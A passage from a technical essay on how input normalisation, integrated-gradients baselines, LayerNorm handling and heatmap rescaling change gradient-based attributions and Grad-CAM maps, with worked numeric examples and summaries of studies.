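| Gradient times input | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.50 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
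| Exact integral, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | 0.87 | −1.71 | −1.71 | 4.22 | 1.67 |
| Exact integral, $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ | 1.64 | −2.74 | −2.74 | 5.50 | 1.67 |

Reducing $\varepsilon$ changes the network's output by less than one part in a hundred million, but nearly doubles the darkest pixel's attribution. The attributions sum to the correct total in both cases, but the individual scores keep growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so they do not converge.

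The 50-step version evaluates the gradient at $\alpha$ = 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, and misses the sliver. Because the network receives the same array each time, the result is gradient times input multiplied by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{50}\approx4.5$. A thousand steps would raise the multiplier to 7.5 without changing the pattern. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved that the same failure occurs in normalisation layers inside transformers. With a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the total attribution goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

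Holding the statistics fixed solves the problem only if the analyst uses the input's own mean and standard deviation along the whole path. Some code instead recomputes the statistics at every step and only stops derivatives from flowing through them. The $1/\alpha$ growth then remains, and after 50 steps the lesion's attribution is 15, although the score is only 1.67.

A simpler solution is to compute attributions for the normalised image from a baseline of zeros, which represents a flat image of any shade. The lesion then gets an attribution of 1.67 and the other pixels get zero. Another solution is to use a real scan as the baseline, since a blend of two scans normally keeps some contrast. But the attributions will generally still depend on whether the path is straight in raw or normalised values, because each point on the path has its own mean and standard deviation, and affine scale invariance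 requires the same constants at every point.

### Measurements from ConwayNet

Cohen and Gilmore (2026) measured both the effect of fixed statistics and the growth of the gradient in *ConwayNet*. They add a rule inspired by Conway's Game of Life to the layers of image classifiers. In their convolutional network, the first rule normalises each image channel by its own median and its largest deviation from that median. Their published saliency maps hold these statistics fixed, and in an appendix they call the result a "surrogate" for the true derivative.

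The first test used the rule alone and stretched the image's contrast about its median. The output did not change, matching the exact gradient's slope of zero, but the surrogate gave a slope of −9.0. In a random direction, the measured slope and the exact gradient were both −2.86, while the surrogate gave −1.49.

They then compared the surrogate and exact maps for trained networks on eight sets of small images, mostly handwritten characters. The two maps ranked pixels almost identically, with median correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, although the typical difference between them was 48% to 75% of the surrogate map's size. The choice hardly mattered for a reader who only looks at where the heatmap is bright, but it mattered a great deal for predicting the effect of a contrast change, where the surrogate's error was 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value. Even the exact gradient did not match measurements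 in random directions well. Many background pixels tie for the median, so the function has a kink there and no single derivative is right on both sides.

In another test, Cohen and Gilmore reduced the contrast of digits and of noise images towards uniform grey, the path integrated gradients would follow from a grey baseline. As the contrast fell from 0.1 to 0.000001, the input gradient grew from about 30 to about a million, in both the surrogate and the exact form. At a contrast of 0.00001 a digit is invisible, but the network still classified 80% of the greyscale digits correctly, compared with 94% at 0.1. The gradients at that contrast describe the network's behaviour there accurately, but they will make up most of any map that averages them with gradients from the visible image.

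The network also assigned every uniform image to the same class with a probability of 1.00, so no uniform image is a neutral baseline for it.

### Normalisation layers inside transformers

Transformers, used in most language models and many image classifiers, contain similar steps throughout. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's internal features and divides by their standard deviation (a token is a word fragment or image patch). RMSNorm, a common variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Attribution methods that pass scores back through these layers are subject to the same cancellation as raw-pixel attributions.

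Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived its size. When gradient times input passes back through LayerNorm, the total score shrinks by the factor

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$$

which is almost zero for any ordinary input. Their remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. They keep the derivative of the mean, because subtracting a mean is a linear operation and causes no trouble. The network's output stays the same and only the explanation changes.

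Holding the statistics fixed has become the usual approach. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that it makes the layer linear, so gradient times input can implement the rule directly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same trick as common in research that traces a model's output back to its internal components. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a recent method called DAVE also holds LayerNorm's statistics fixed. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) split a vision-language model's output among the tokens that contributed to it, and divide every contribution by the deviation of the complete final representation. Dividing each contribution by its own deviation would inflate small contributions to the size of large ones.

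The correction seems to improve the ranking of features. Ali and colleagues rebuilt film reviews word by word, starting with the most relevant words, and measured how quickly the model recovered the correct sentiment. On one dataset, gradient times input scored 0.847 (higher is better). Holding only the attention weights constant, since they also cause problems in transformers, raised the score to 0.855. Holding only LayerNorm's standard deviation constant raised it to 0.907, and holding both constant raised it to 0.908. On handwritten digits, the LayerNorm correction produced a much smaller gain, from 0.942 to 0.947.

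Mehri and colleagues deleted image patches in order of attribution and scored each method by how far accuracy fell. On one vision transformer, their fully corrected method scored 74.1. Removing the LayerNorm correction lowered the score to 55.3, only slightly above the uncorrected method's 50.9. But removing the attention correction as well raised it to 63.6, so the corrections interact and the drop to 55.3 doesn't isolate LayerNorm's importance.

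These results do not mean that the discarded derivatives are wrong. When Xu and colleagues trained networks with the mean and deviation held constant in the backward pass, most did worse, and an English–Vietnamese translation model fell from 31.6 to 27.7 on BLEU, a standard translation score. Training depends on how the output will respond to a small change, including the change in the statistics. It is reasonable to hold the statistics constant when an attribution divides up the existing output.

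A collapsed total is easy to miss because the heatmap can still look right. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended an existing propagation method to five vision transformers without adding rules for all their layers. On four of them the pixel scores summed to zero, yet the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of images. One cause was that some normalisation layers in the software bypassed the correction without an error message, so the team added a check that stops the program when this happens. With their own rules, the scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the output, which still does not fully account for the prediction.

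They could not solve the case most like per-image z-scoring. MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, has layers that normalise over the entire spatial map, so every location depends on the whole image. Holding the spatial mean fixed made the maps worse at locating objects and did not bring the sums closer to the output.

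## Grad-CAM, input scale and the scaling of the heatmap

Grad-CAM starts from a hidden layer instead of the pixels, so it avoids most of the trouble that normalisation causes for pixel-level maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map for a class $c$ as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
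2. Take the class score $y^c$ before the softmax (the final step, which turns scores into probabilities) and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, and set negative totals to zero:

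$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose two feature maps have three cells each, with activations (4, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 2) and weights 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum is (2, −0.5, −1), and the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues set negative cells to zero because these probably belong to other classes, and found that localisation got worse without this step. They use the last convolutional layer because it detects complex patterns but still records roughly where they are. In VGG, this layer's grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the enlarged heatmaps look smooth.

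### Why an equivalent network gives the same map

In an equivalent network, the adjusted first layer cancels the normalisation, so its output is unchanged. Every later layer has the same weights and receives the same inputs, so the feature maps $A^k$ are identical in the two networks.

The gradients are identical too. Let $h$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that $y^c=h(A)$. The adjustment only changes weights and biases before $A$, so both networks have the same $h$ and evaluate it at the same point. The weights $\alpha_k^c$ and the final map are therefore the same whether the normalisation shifts the pixels, rescales them or does both. Grad-CAM++ is also unchanged, because its higher-order derivatives are taken at the hidden layer too.

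Input normalisation by itself therefore doesn't make Grad-CAM more faithful, because it changes neither the map nor the behaviour the map is supposed to describe. Per-image normalisation also doesn't cause the problems it causes for raw-pixel gradients, since Grad-CAM never differentiates through the image's mean and standard deviation.

Some variants work at the pixel level and lose this invariance. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, which grows by a factor of $\sigma_i$ when the input is divided by $\sigma_i$. Score-CAM and similar methods use the feature maps to mask the input and measure the change in the class score, so the result depends on the value that masked pixels take. *SS-CAM* (2020), for example, normalises its images with ImageNet's means and standard deviations, then sets its baseline image to zero "for simplicity", which makes the baseline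 ImageNet's average colour rather than black. Integrated Grad-CAM and RSI-Grad-CAM follow a path from a baseline image to the input, so an analyst who normalises the data has to normalise the baseline too.

Invariance to input scale does not make Grad-CAM accurate. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that Grad-CAM produces smooth maps by explaining a simplified surrogate of the network, which loses some faithfulness. Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations, so it has an implicit baseline of zero activation inside the network. After a ReLU, zero usually means that the network did not detect a pattern, which makes it a sensible baseline, though nobody chose it for the question at hand. Rescaling the input changes neither the surrogate nor this baseline.

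### The exception at the image border

Convolutional layers usually pad their input with zeros so that a filter centred on an edge pixel has a full set of values. These zeros represent black when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, but after z-scoring they represent the average colour, so the padding acts as a grey frame around the picture.

If pixels have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, normalisation changes black from 0 to −3. On a brain scan with a black background, a first-layer filter that subtracts each pixel from its left neighbour originally outputs 0 at the left border, because the padding and the pixel are both 0. In the equivalent network for normalised input, the filter has weights of 40 and −40, so it outputs 40 × 0 − 40 × (−3) = 120 at the border. This is the response to an edge between mid-grey and black, although the scan has no edge there.

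Padding the first layer with −3 instead of 0 fixes this. The later layers can keep their zero padding because it surrounds hidden activations, which are then the same in both networks. Dividing by 255 causes no border problem, since black stays at zero.

Without the fix, the error can spread far from the border. Each cell in VGG-16's last convolutional layer depends on a region 196 pixels wide, so the first layer's padding can affect all but the four central cells of the 14 by 14 grid. Distant pixels usually have little influence, so the visible differences should mostly be near the borders. But a change at the border can also alter the gradients in later layers, and therefore the weights for the whole map.

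Several studies confirm that padding and surrounding colour affect what a network computes, but they measured activations or predictions, not Grad-CAM maps. *Mind the Pad* (2020) found lines in hidden feature maps that resembled nothing in the scenes, and isolated them by feeding the network an all-zero image. The first layer showed no artefacts, because the image and its padding had the same value, but later layers did. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) placed images on black, white and mean-coloured canvases, using networks trained without padding. The black canvas produced strong background activations, while the other two mostly did not. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) found that zero padding raised the labelling error rate at the edges of aerial image patches by up to 35%, and noted that the size of the effect depends on the statistics of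 the data.

If two maps differ for this reason, the two networks are not quite equivalent. Each map still describes its own network, and the difference is not evidence that one map is more faithful.

### A trained network on the wrong scale

A different problem arises when a network trained on pixels between 0 and 1 receives pixels from 0 to 255. Here nothing in the first layer compensates for the change of scale.

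The simplest case is a ReLU network with no biases, including none in its normalisation layers. Multiplying the input by a positive constant $s$ multiplies every activation by $s$ and leaves each ReLU on or off as before. The gradients of the score with respect to the hidden layer do not change. The weights $\alpha_k^c$ therefore stay the same while the feature maps grow, and

$$L^c(sx)=s\,L^c(x)$$

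The heatmap looks identical after scaling for display. The predicted class also stays the same, but the network's confidence changes. Scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give the first a probability of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 255 gives 510 and 255, which raises that probability to 100% to any precision a computer normally uses.

Almost all real networks have biases. Their effect is easiest to see by writing the network's score as $f(x;b)$, where $b$ stands for all the biases together:

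$$f(sx;b)=s\,f(x;b/s)$$

Feeding in pixels 255 times too large is the same as dividing every bias by 255 and then scaling up the output. Biases often act as thresholds, which the network then loses.

A toy tumour detector looks at three pixels. Its single feature map is $A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, which responds only to bright tissue. Its tumour score is the sum of the three activations minus 0.2, and a positive score means "tumour". The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is the same as the feature map.

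| Scan and scale | Pixels | Feature map | Score | Map scaled by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, 0 to 1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tumour, 0 to 255 | 229.5, 102, 0 | 229, 101.5, 0 | 330.3 | 1, 0.44, 0 |
| Healthy, 0 to 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 | Blank |
| Healthy, 0 to 255 | 102, 102, 0 | 101.5, 101.5, 0 | 202.8 | 1, 1, 0 |

When the input is on the wrong scale, the detector reports a tumour in the healthy scan, and the heatmap highlights all of the tissue. The heatmap is faithful to this wrong prediction because the detector did respond to all of the tissue. Blacking out the tissue would lower the score from 202.8 to −0.2, even though a radiologist would call the heatmap nonsense.

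The opposite mistake, dividing by 255 twice, makes every pixel too dark to pass the threshold, so the detector classifies both scans as healthy and both maps are blank. Scaling every image the same way doesn't prevent this, because the scaling must also match that of the training data. Correct scaling restores the right prediction, and a Grad-CAM map of that prediction is more useful, though not necessarily more accurate.

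### The nearest experiments

Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no controlled test of how input normalisation affects Grad-CAM. For an equivalent network, the effect can be derived algebraically, so an experiment would mainly check the software. Measurements would be more useful for networks fed inputs on the wrong scale, where the effect depends on the biases.

The closest test is by Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*. They took a ResNet50 classifier and 50 photographs, and distorted the photographs with noise, blur, changes of perspective and uniform changes in brightness. They left the network as it was, so the brightness test resembles the scaling mistake above, in a milder form. For Grad-CAM and two other methods, they measured stability as the largest ratio

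$$\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

where $e_x$ is the map for the original image $x$ and $e_{x'}$ the map for its distorted copy. A low ratio means that the map changes little for a given change in the image. They analysed images separately if the distortion had changed the predicted label, which is a sensible precaution, because a map ought to change when the prediction does.

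For several kinds of distortion, the stability scores agreed with how closely the maps matched records of where people look. Zhukov and colleagues conclude that stability can stand in for human data when none exists. The human data came from people moving a mouse to sharpen parts of a picture, so the agreement links stability to plausibility rather than fidelity to the network. The stability ratio also depends on the units of the input. Dividing the pixels by 255 makes it 255 times as large, even if the maps don't change.

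*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared gradient-based maps with constant maps that ignored the image, using 184 images. The constant maps had a sensitivity to noise of exactly 0, against 0.91 to 1.09 for the gradient methods. They also had lower infidelity, which measures the gap between a perturbation's actual effect and the effect the map predicts, at about 1.1 to 1.2 against 2.14 for Grad-CAM. A constant map is perfectly stable without being faithful to the model, so a finding that scaling had made Grad-CAM more stable would need a separate check of fidelity.

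Other studies vary the image or the training data in ways beyond scaling. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) generates Grad-CAM maps for several ways of turning a program into an image, and *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) uses the maps to study data augmentation.

### Uneven gradients and blank maps

A fixed rescaling of the input leaves Grad-CAM unchanged, but the size of the numbers inside the network can still cause problems. Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that identifies radioactive sources from their gamma-ray spectra in *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification* (2023). A spectrum counts the rays detected at each energy, and the low-energy end can have orders of magnitude more counts than the rest. The standard formula produced strange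 maps. The team suspected the averaging step, because very large gradients near the low-energy end were dominating the average for the whole spectrum.

Suppose a feature map has two cells. The low-energy cell has a gradient of 100 and an activation of 0, and the high-energy cell has a gradient of −1 and an activation of 5. The average gradient is 49.5, so Grad-CAM gives the high-energy cell a score of 247.5, which looks like strong evidence for the source. But that cell's gradient is negative, so increasing its activation would lower the class score. Multiplying each cell's gradient by its activation, without averaging first, gives scores of 0 and −5, so the high-energy cell no longer appears as evidence for the source.

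Bandstra and colleagues made this change and found the maps easier to understand. They still considered gradient-based methods unpredictable for low-energy sources and recommended SHAP, which masks parts of the input instead. Rescaling the spectra would not have solved the problem in an equivalent network, because the hidden gradients would have been just as uneven. A nonlinear step such as taking logarithms, followed by retraining, might have helped by producing a different network.

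The averaging can also go wrong on ordinary images. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) summed the values in each map and checked whether the total rose with the model's class score. On MNIST digits, the correlation was −0.678 for Grad-CAM, so higher scores tended to go with weaker maps. It was 0.545 for a version that multiplies cell by cell, like the gamma-ray fix. They attribute the negative correlation to the averaging, which they consider unsuitable for MNIST because the digits are mostly in the centre of the image.

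A different problem occurs when the network is almost certain. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax, but some software uses the probability $p$ after it. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its own class score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. The values in the heatmap shrink with it. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of guitar picks that a VGG-19 network recognised with a probability of 100%, but the Grad-CAM map was too faint to see.

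Scaling the map for display should bring it back, but the formula divides by the map's range, which may be close to zero. Lucas and colleagues therefore add a small constant:

$$L_{\text{norm}}=\frac{L-\min L}{\max L-\min L+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, a map with a range of $10^{-8}$ reaches half brightness, and one with a range of $10^{-10}$ reaches 1%. In a test on 12,525 ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM produced such dark maps when the output was close to 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ brightens them, but finding the right value takes trial and error. The paper reporting this test suggests removing the softmax or using its own method, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image.

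An input on the wrong scale could blank out a heatmap in this way. In the bias-free network above, multiplying the pixels by 255 raised the probability from 73% to 100%. The map from the pre-softmax score became 255 times stronger, but a map from the probability would vanish. An analyst who then corrected the scale would see the heatmap reappear, and might conclude that normalisation had improved the explanation.

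### Rescaling the finished heatmap

Most software also scales the heatmap after computing it. *HMC-net*, a system for recognising breast cancer in mammograms, applies min–max scaling to each map separately before laying it over the image. This step is separate from input normalisation, although papers may use the same word and formula for both.

Within one image, min–max scaling preserves the order of the pixels, so it cannot change which region ranks first. The localisation test in the original Grad-CAM paper is unaffected by a map's overall strength for a similar reason. It draws a box around the largest region above 15% of the map's own maximum. But scaling each map separately makes weak evidence look as strong as strong evidence:

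| Map | Raw values | Scaled by its own range | Divided by a shared maximum of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0, 2, 8 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Weak evidence | 0, 0.02, 0.08 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.0025, 0.01 |

Subtracting the minimum can also hide evidence that covers the whole image. A map of (5, 5, 6) becomes (0, 0, 1), as if only the last cell mattered.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. When each map was scaled separately, the "dog" map for a picture of a cat was brighter than the one for a correctly classified dog. They propose a common scale for the whole dataset, using an S-shaped curve (a hyperbolic tangent) set by the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values. Unlike a hard cut-off, the curve keeps some difference between values outside that range. They also keep the negative values that Grad-CAM normally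 discards.

The table shows the correlation between the total of each Grad-CAM map and the model's class score, before and after these changes.

| Dataset | Separate scales | Common scale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.999 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.532 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.849 | 0.983 |
| MRI | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| MNIST | −0.678 | −0.811 |

These gains are less impressive than they look. Part of the improvement may come from keeping the negative values rather than from the common scale. For some networks, a near-perfect correlation is also guaranteed. A ResNet averages its last feature maps and passes them through a single linear layer, so the total of the Grad-CAM map, including negative values, equals the class score minus a constant. The correlation would be just as high if the map had the same total but highlighted the wrong places. On MNIST,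 where the averaged gradients were the problem, the common scale made the correlation more negative. The proposal makes a map's brightness a better indicator of the strength of the evidence, but these results do not show that the map locates the evidence any better.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* also favours a common scale, and sets it by a simpler rule for its maps of diseased and damaged barley grains. It recommends dividing every map by the 99th percentile of all the values in the set, because if the largest value is used, a single outlier can make all the other maps look blank. The drawback is that the top 1% of pixels all get the darkest colour. In a set of 100 images, that is as many pixels as one entire image, so differences within the few strongest maps could disappear.

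A common scale also requires the raw values to be comparable. If the software takes gradients after the softmax, the most confident predictions have the faintest maps, and a common scale would make them look like the predictions with the least evidence. Scaling each map separately hides this problem. Anyone who adopts a common scale for Grad-CAM should therefore take gradients of the score before the softmax.

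Several views of one patient can also share a scale. *Multi-pose-based convolutional neural network model* diagnoses narrowing of the lower spinal canal from images in three postures (neutral, bending forwards and bending backwards). It normalises by the maximum over all three, so that the heatmaps show which posture mattered most as well as which region. But it first normalises the values within each posture, which may remove some of the differences the shared scale is meant to reveal.

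Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2024) make a similar choice in *CAManim*, which animates the heatmaps of a single network layer by layer. Scaling each layer separately shows which pixels matter most at that layer, while a shared scale shows where in the network the activation for the class is strongest. In their example, an early block of DenseNet161 looks much fainter on the shared scale. This may be partly because its grid is finer. For a standard input, the block has 56 by 56 cells and the last layer has 7 by 7, so the same total evidence would be spread over 64 times as many cells.

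## What happens when models are trained on differently scaled inputs

An equivalent network gives the same Grad-CAM map as the original because only its first layer differs. A new network trained on the rescaled data can have different weights in every layer, so any of its maps may change, including Grad-CAM maps.

The two networks could still compute the same function, but training decides which function each network ends up with, and training depends on scale.

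### How scale affects what a model learns

Networks trained on differently scaled inputs usually differ from the first training step. Software draws the starting weights at random regardless of the data's scale, so pixels from 0 to 255 make the first layer's weighted sums 255 times as large as pixels from 0 to 1 would.

Gradient descent also learns the weights of differently scaled features at different speeds. Suppose the two features in the drinks model are centred and vary independently. Each step then reduces the error in a feature's weight by a fraction proportional to that feature's variance, which is 1.6 billion for income in dollars and 25 for temperature. A step size that corrects the income weight in one step reduces the error in the temperature weight by less than two millionths of a percent, and a step size more than twice as large makes training diverge. After a million steps,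 the temperature weight would be about 0.008 instead of 0.5. On z-scored data, one step would correct both weights.

An attribution for the half-trained model would correctly show that temperature hardly affects the model's predictions, even though temperature does matter for the households. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam, make the difference much smaller.

Penalties on large weights, which many models use to avoid overfitting, also depend on scale. If the analyst adds $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the mean squared error, the fitted weight is

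$$\hat w_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight without a penalty. In raw units, $\lambda=25$ halves the temperature weight and leaves the income weight almost untouched. On z-scored data every $\sigma_i$ is 1, so any penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion, and $\lambda=1$ halves them. The table shows the results for the household with a temperature of 21 °C and an income of $60,000, with attributions measured from the average household.

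| Fit | Predicted spending | Temperature | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $16.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Raw units, $\lambda=25$ | $16.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Z-scored, $\lambda=1$ | $15.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each row is an exact explanation of its own model. Income counts for four times as much as temperature in the second model and twice as much in the third. No choice of $\lambda$ on z-scored data would reproduce the second model.

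Scaling the inputs only for the analysis, as Najafi and colleagues do, avoids all of this.

### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024) test scaling most directly in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They simulated data so that they would know each feature's true effect. Each dataset had 12 features, and the outcome was the sum of a separate effect from each feature that mattered. They trained networks on unscaled, z-scored and max–abs scaled data, and repeated the simulation 200 times. They scored each attribution method by the correlation between its attributions and the true effects on 1,000 test cases.

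Methods with a zero baseline did worse when the data were not centred, especially for non-linear effects. Max–abs scaling did not solve this, because it divides the data by a constant without centring them. For methods that let the analyst choose a baseline, using the mean instead of zero fixed the problem.

The repair matters more than the damage for the claim about normalisation, because changing the baseline afterwards would not have made up for the lack of centring if centring had helped mainly by producing better networks. Z-scoring seems to have helped largely because it made the default baseline equal to the average input, and an analyst can set the baseline to the average without changing the training data.

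A small calculation shows why non-linear effects suffer most. Take one feature $x$ that follows a standard normal distribution, and suppose that a model has learned its effect exactly. Now record the feature on a scale whose zero lies $m$ standard deviations below the mean. If the effect is $x^2$, gradient times input gives

$$2x\,(x+m)=2x^2+2mx$$

The second term is unrelated to the true effect. Over many cases, the correlation between this score and $x^2$ is $1/\sqrt{1+m^2/2}$, which falls from 1 at $m=0$ to 0.33 at $m=4$. For a linear effect such as $3x$, the score is $3x+3m$, so the shift adds the same amount in every case and the correlation stays at 1.

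| Method | Linear effect, $m=0$ | Linear effect, $m=4$ | Squared effect, $m=0$ | Squared effect, $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a poor baseline does not hurt integrated gradients. In a perfectly additive model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount in every case. But a trained network is only approximately additive, and only where it had training data. If zero lies far outside the data, the path from the baseline crosses a region where training did not constrain the network, and one feature's attribution can then depend on the values of the others. This is probably part of why zero was a bad baseline for real networks, and it is a reason to prefer the mean even for someone who does not care what the baseline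 represents.

Raw gradients did not recover local effects under any scaling, as expected from the first row. The gradient of a linear effect is the same for every case, so it can't track an effect that varies from case to case. For the squared effect, the gradient is $2x$, which is positive as often as negative at any given effect size. Rescaling multiplies the gradients by a constant, so it can't change either result.

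The same raw gradients did well at a different task, separating features that matter from features that don't, which Koenen and Wright measured with the F1 score. A feature with no effect has a gradient close to zero everywhere, and a feature with an effect usually does not. So a method can be poor at estimating how much a feature contributed to one prediction and still be good at finding the features the network uses. A paper that reports only one of these tests could conclude that gradients work well or badly, depending on the test.

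The correlations measure agreement with the process that generated the data, not fidelity to the network. The two are the same only if the network has learned the effects well. Koenen and Wright partly check this by reporting the networks' $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that a network explains, for each scaling. But a network with a high $R^2$ can still have some individual effects wrong.

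The simulations also leave out most of what makes images difficult. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two networks can rely on different pixels and make the same predictions. All the networks were dense (fully connected), so the results don't cover convolutional networks or Grad-CAM. *From Deep Neural Network Predictions Toward Understanding* (Koenen, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on disagreement between methods, extends attribution to survival analysis, where a feature's effect can change over time.

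Some researchers already choose a scaling for the sake of the explanation. In *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022) scaled engine sensor readings to between 0.1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and they suggest that others apply similar preprocessing. They did this because a value of zero cancels any weight it multiplies, so a sensor at its minimum would seem irrelevant. This is the blind spot of a zero baseline. The new range keeps the baseline but moves the blind spot to a reading that no engine produced, 11% of the range below the lowest one in the data. For a table with positive and negative features, they used max–abs scaling to keep zero where it was. That makes sense if zero has a meaning, such as no debt, but the simulations suggest it is a poor default otherwise.

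### A white-box test in which the yardstick moved

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on models simple enough that the true importance of each feature can be calculated from their parameters. They trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 real tabular datasets. In both models, the log odds of one class against another are a sum with one term per feature, and the researchers used these terms as the true importance scores.

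None of the three methods tested uses gradients. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one example. SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values. Local permutation importance (LPI) replaces one feature's value with values from other examples and averages the change in output. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the true scores after z-scoring, min–max scaling and robust scaling. Robust scaling usually subtracts the median and divides by the spread of the middle half of the data.

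| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Z-score | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | Min–max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression | Robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | Z-score | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | Min–max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | Robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

For logistic regression, LIME does better than SHAP after z-scoring but worse after either of the other scalings. The same reversal appears with two other measures of similarity. The classifiers' predictive performance barely changed, so Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rule it out as the cause. They suggest that the methods may make implicit assumptions about how features are distributed, but leave open why the effect appears for only one kind of model.

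I think much of the answer is that the true scores changed too. For logistic regression, a feature's true score is its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, which is the same as gradient times input. In the drinks model, z-scoring reversed the ranking of the two features by this score.

LPI shows the problem most clearly. In a linear model, replacing a value with values from other examples changes the output, on average, by the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. After z-scoring, the mean is zero, so this change matches the size of the true score. After robust scaling, zero is the median, which is often close to the mean, and after min–max scaling, zero is the minimum. LPI's scores fall in that order, from 0.550 with z-scoring to 0.303 with robust scaling and 0.165 with min–max scaling, and LIME's scores fall in the same order. Even the z-scored result is far from 1, probably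 in part because the categories were coded as zeros and ones and were not centred. SHAP did best with robust scaling, so where zero falls can't be the whole explanation.

For naive Bayes, by contrast, the true score is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the feature's value in the two classes. Changing the units divides both likelihoods by the same number, which cancels. The fitted means and standard deviations rescale with the data, so training on rescaled data gives an essentially equivalent model. With both the model and the true scores essentially unchanged, SHAP's and LPI's scores hardly moved. LIME's rose from 0.552 to 0.641, presumably because of something in LIME itself.

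The logistic regressions themselves may also have differed. They used penalties on the weights, with a strength chosen by search, and these penalties affect features differently under each scaling. Similar accuracy does not rule this out, because models with quite different weights can predict about equally well.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) looks at data engineering more broadly and reports that subtle, common preprocessing choices can significantly alter SHAP explanations. Someone who prepares the data can exploit this to hide the importance of a protected feature with minimal effect on the predictions. The paper also proposes using the technique constructively, by looking for preprocessing that consistently raises the importance of meaningful features. This could lead to models that use better evidence, but it could equally lead to explanations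 that look right for a model that still uses the protected feature. An auditor could not tell from the heatmap or bar chart which had happened.

### A chest X-ray comparison that measured accuracy

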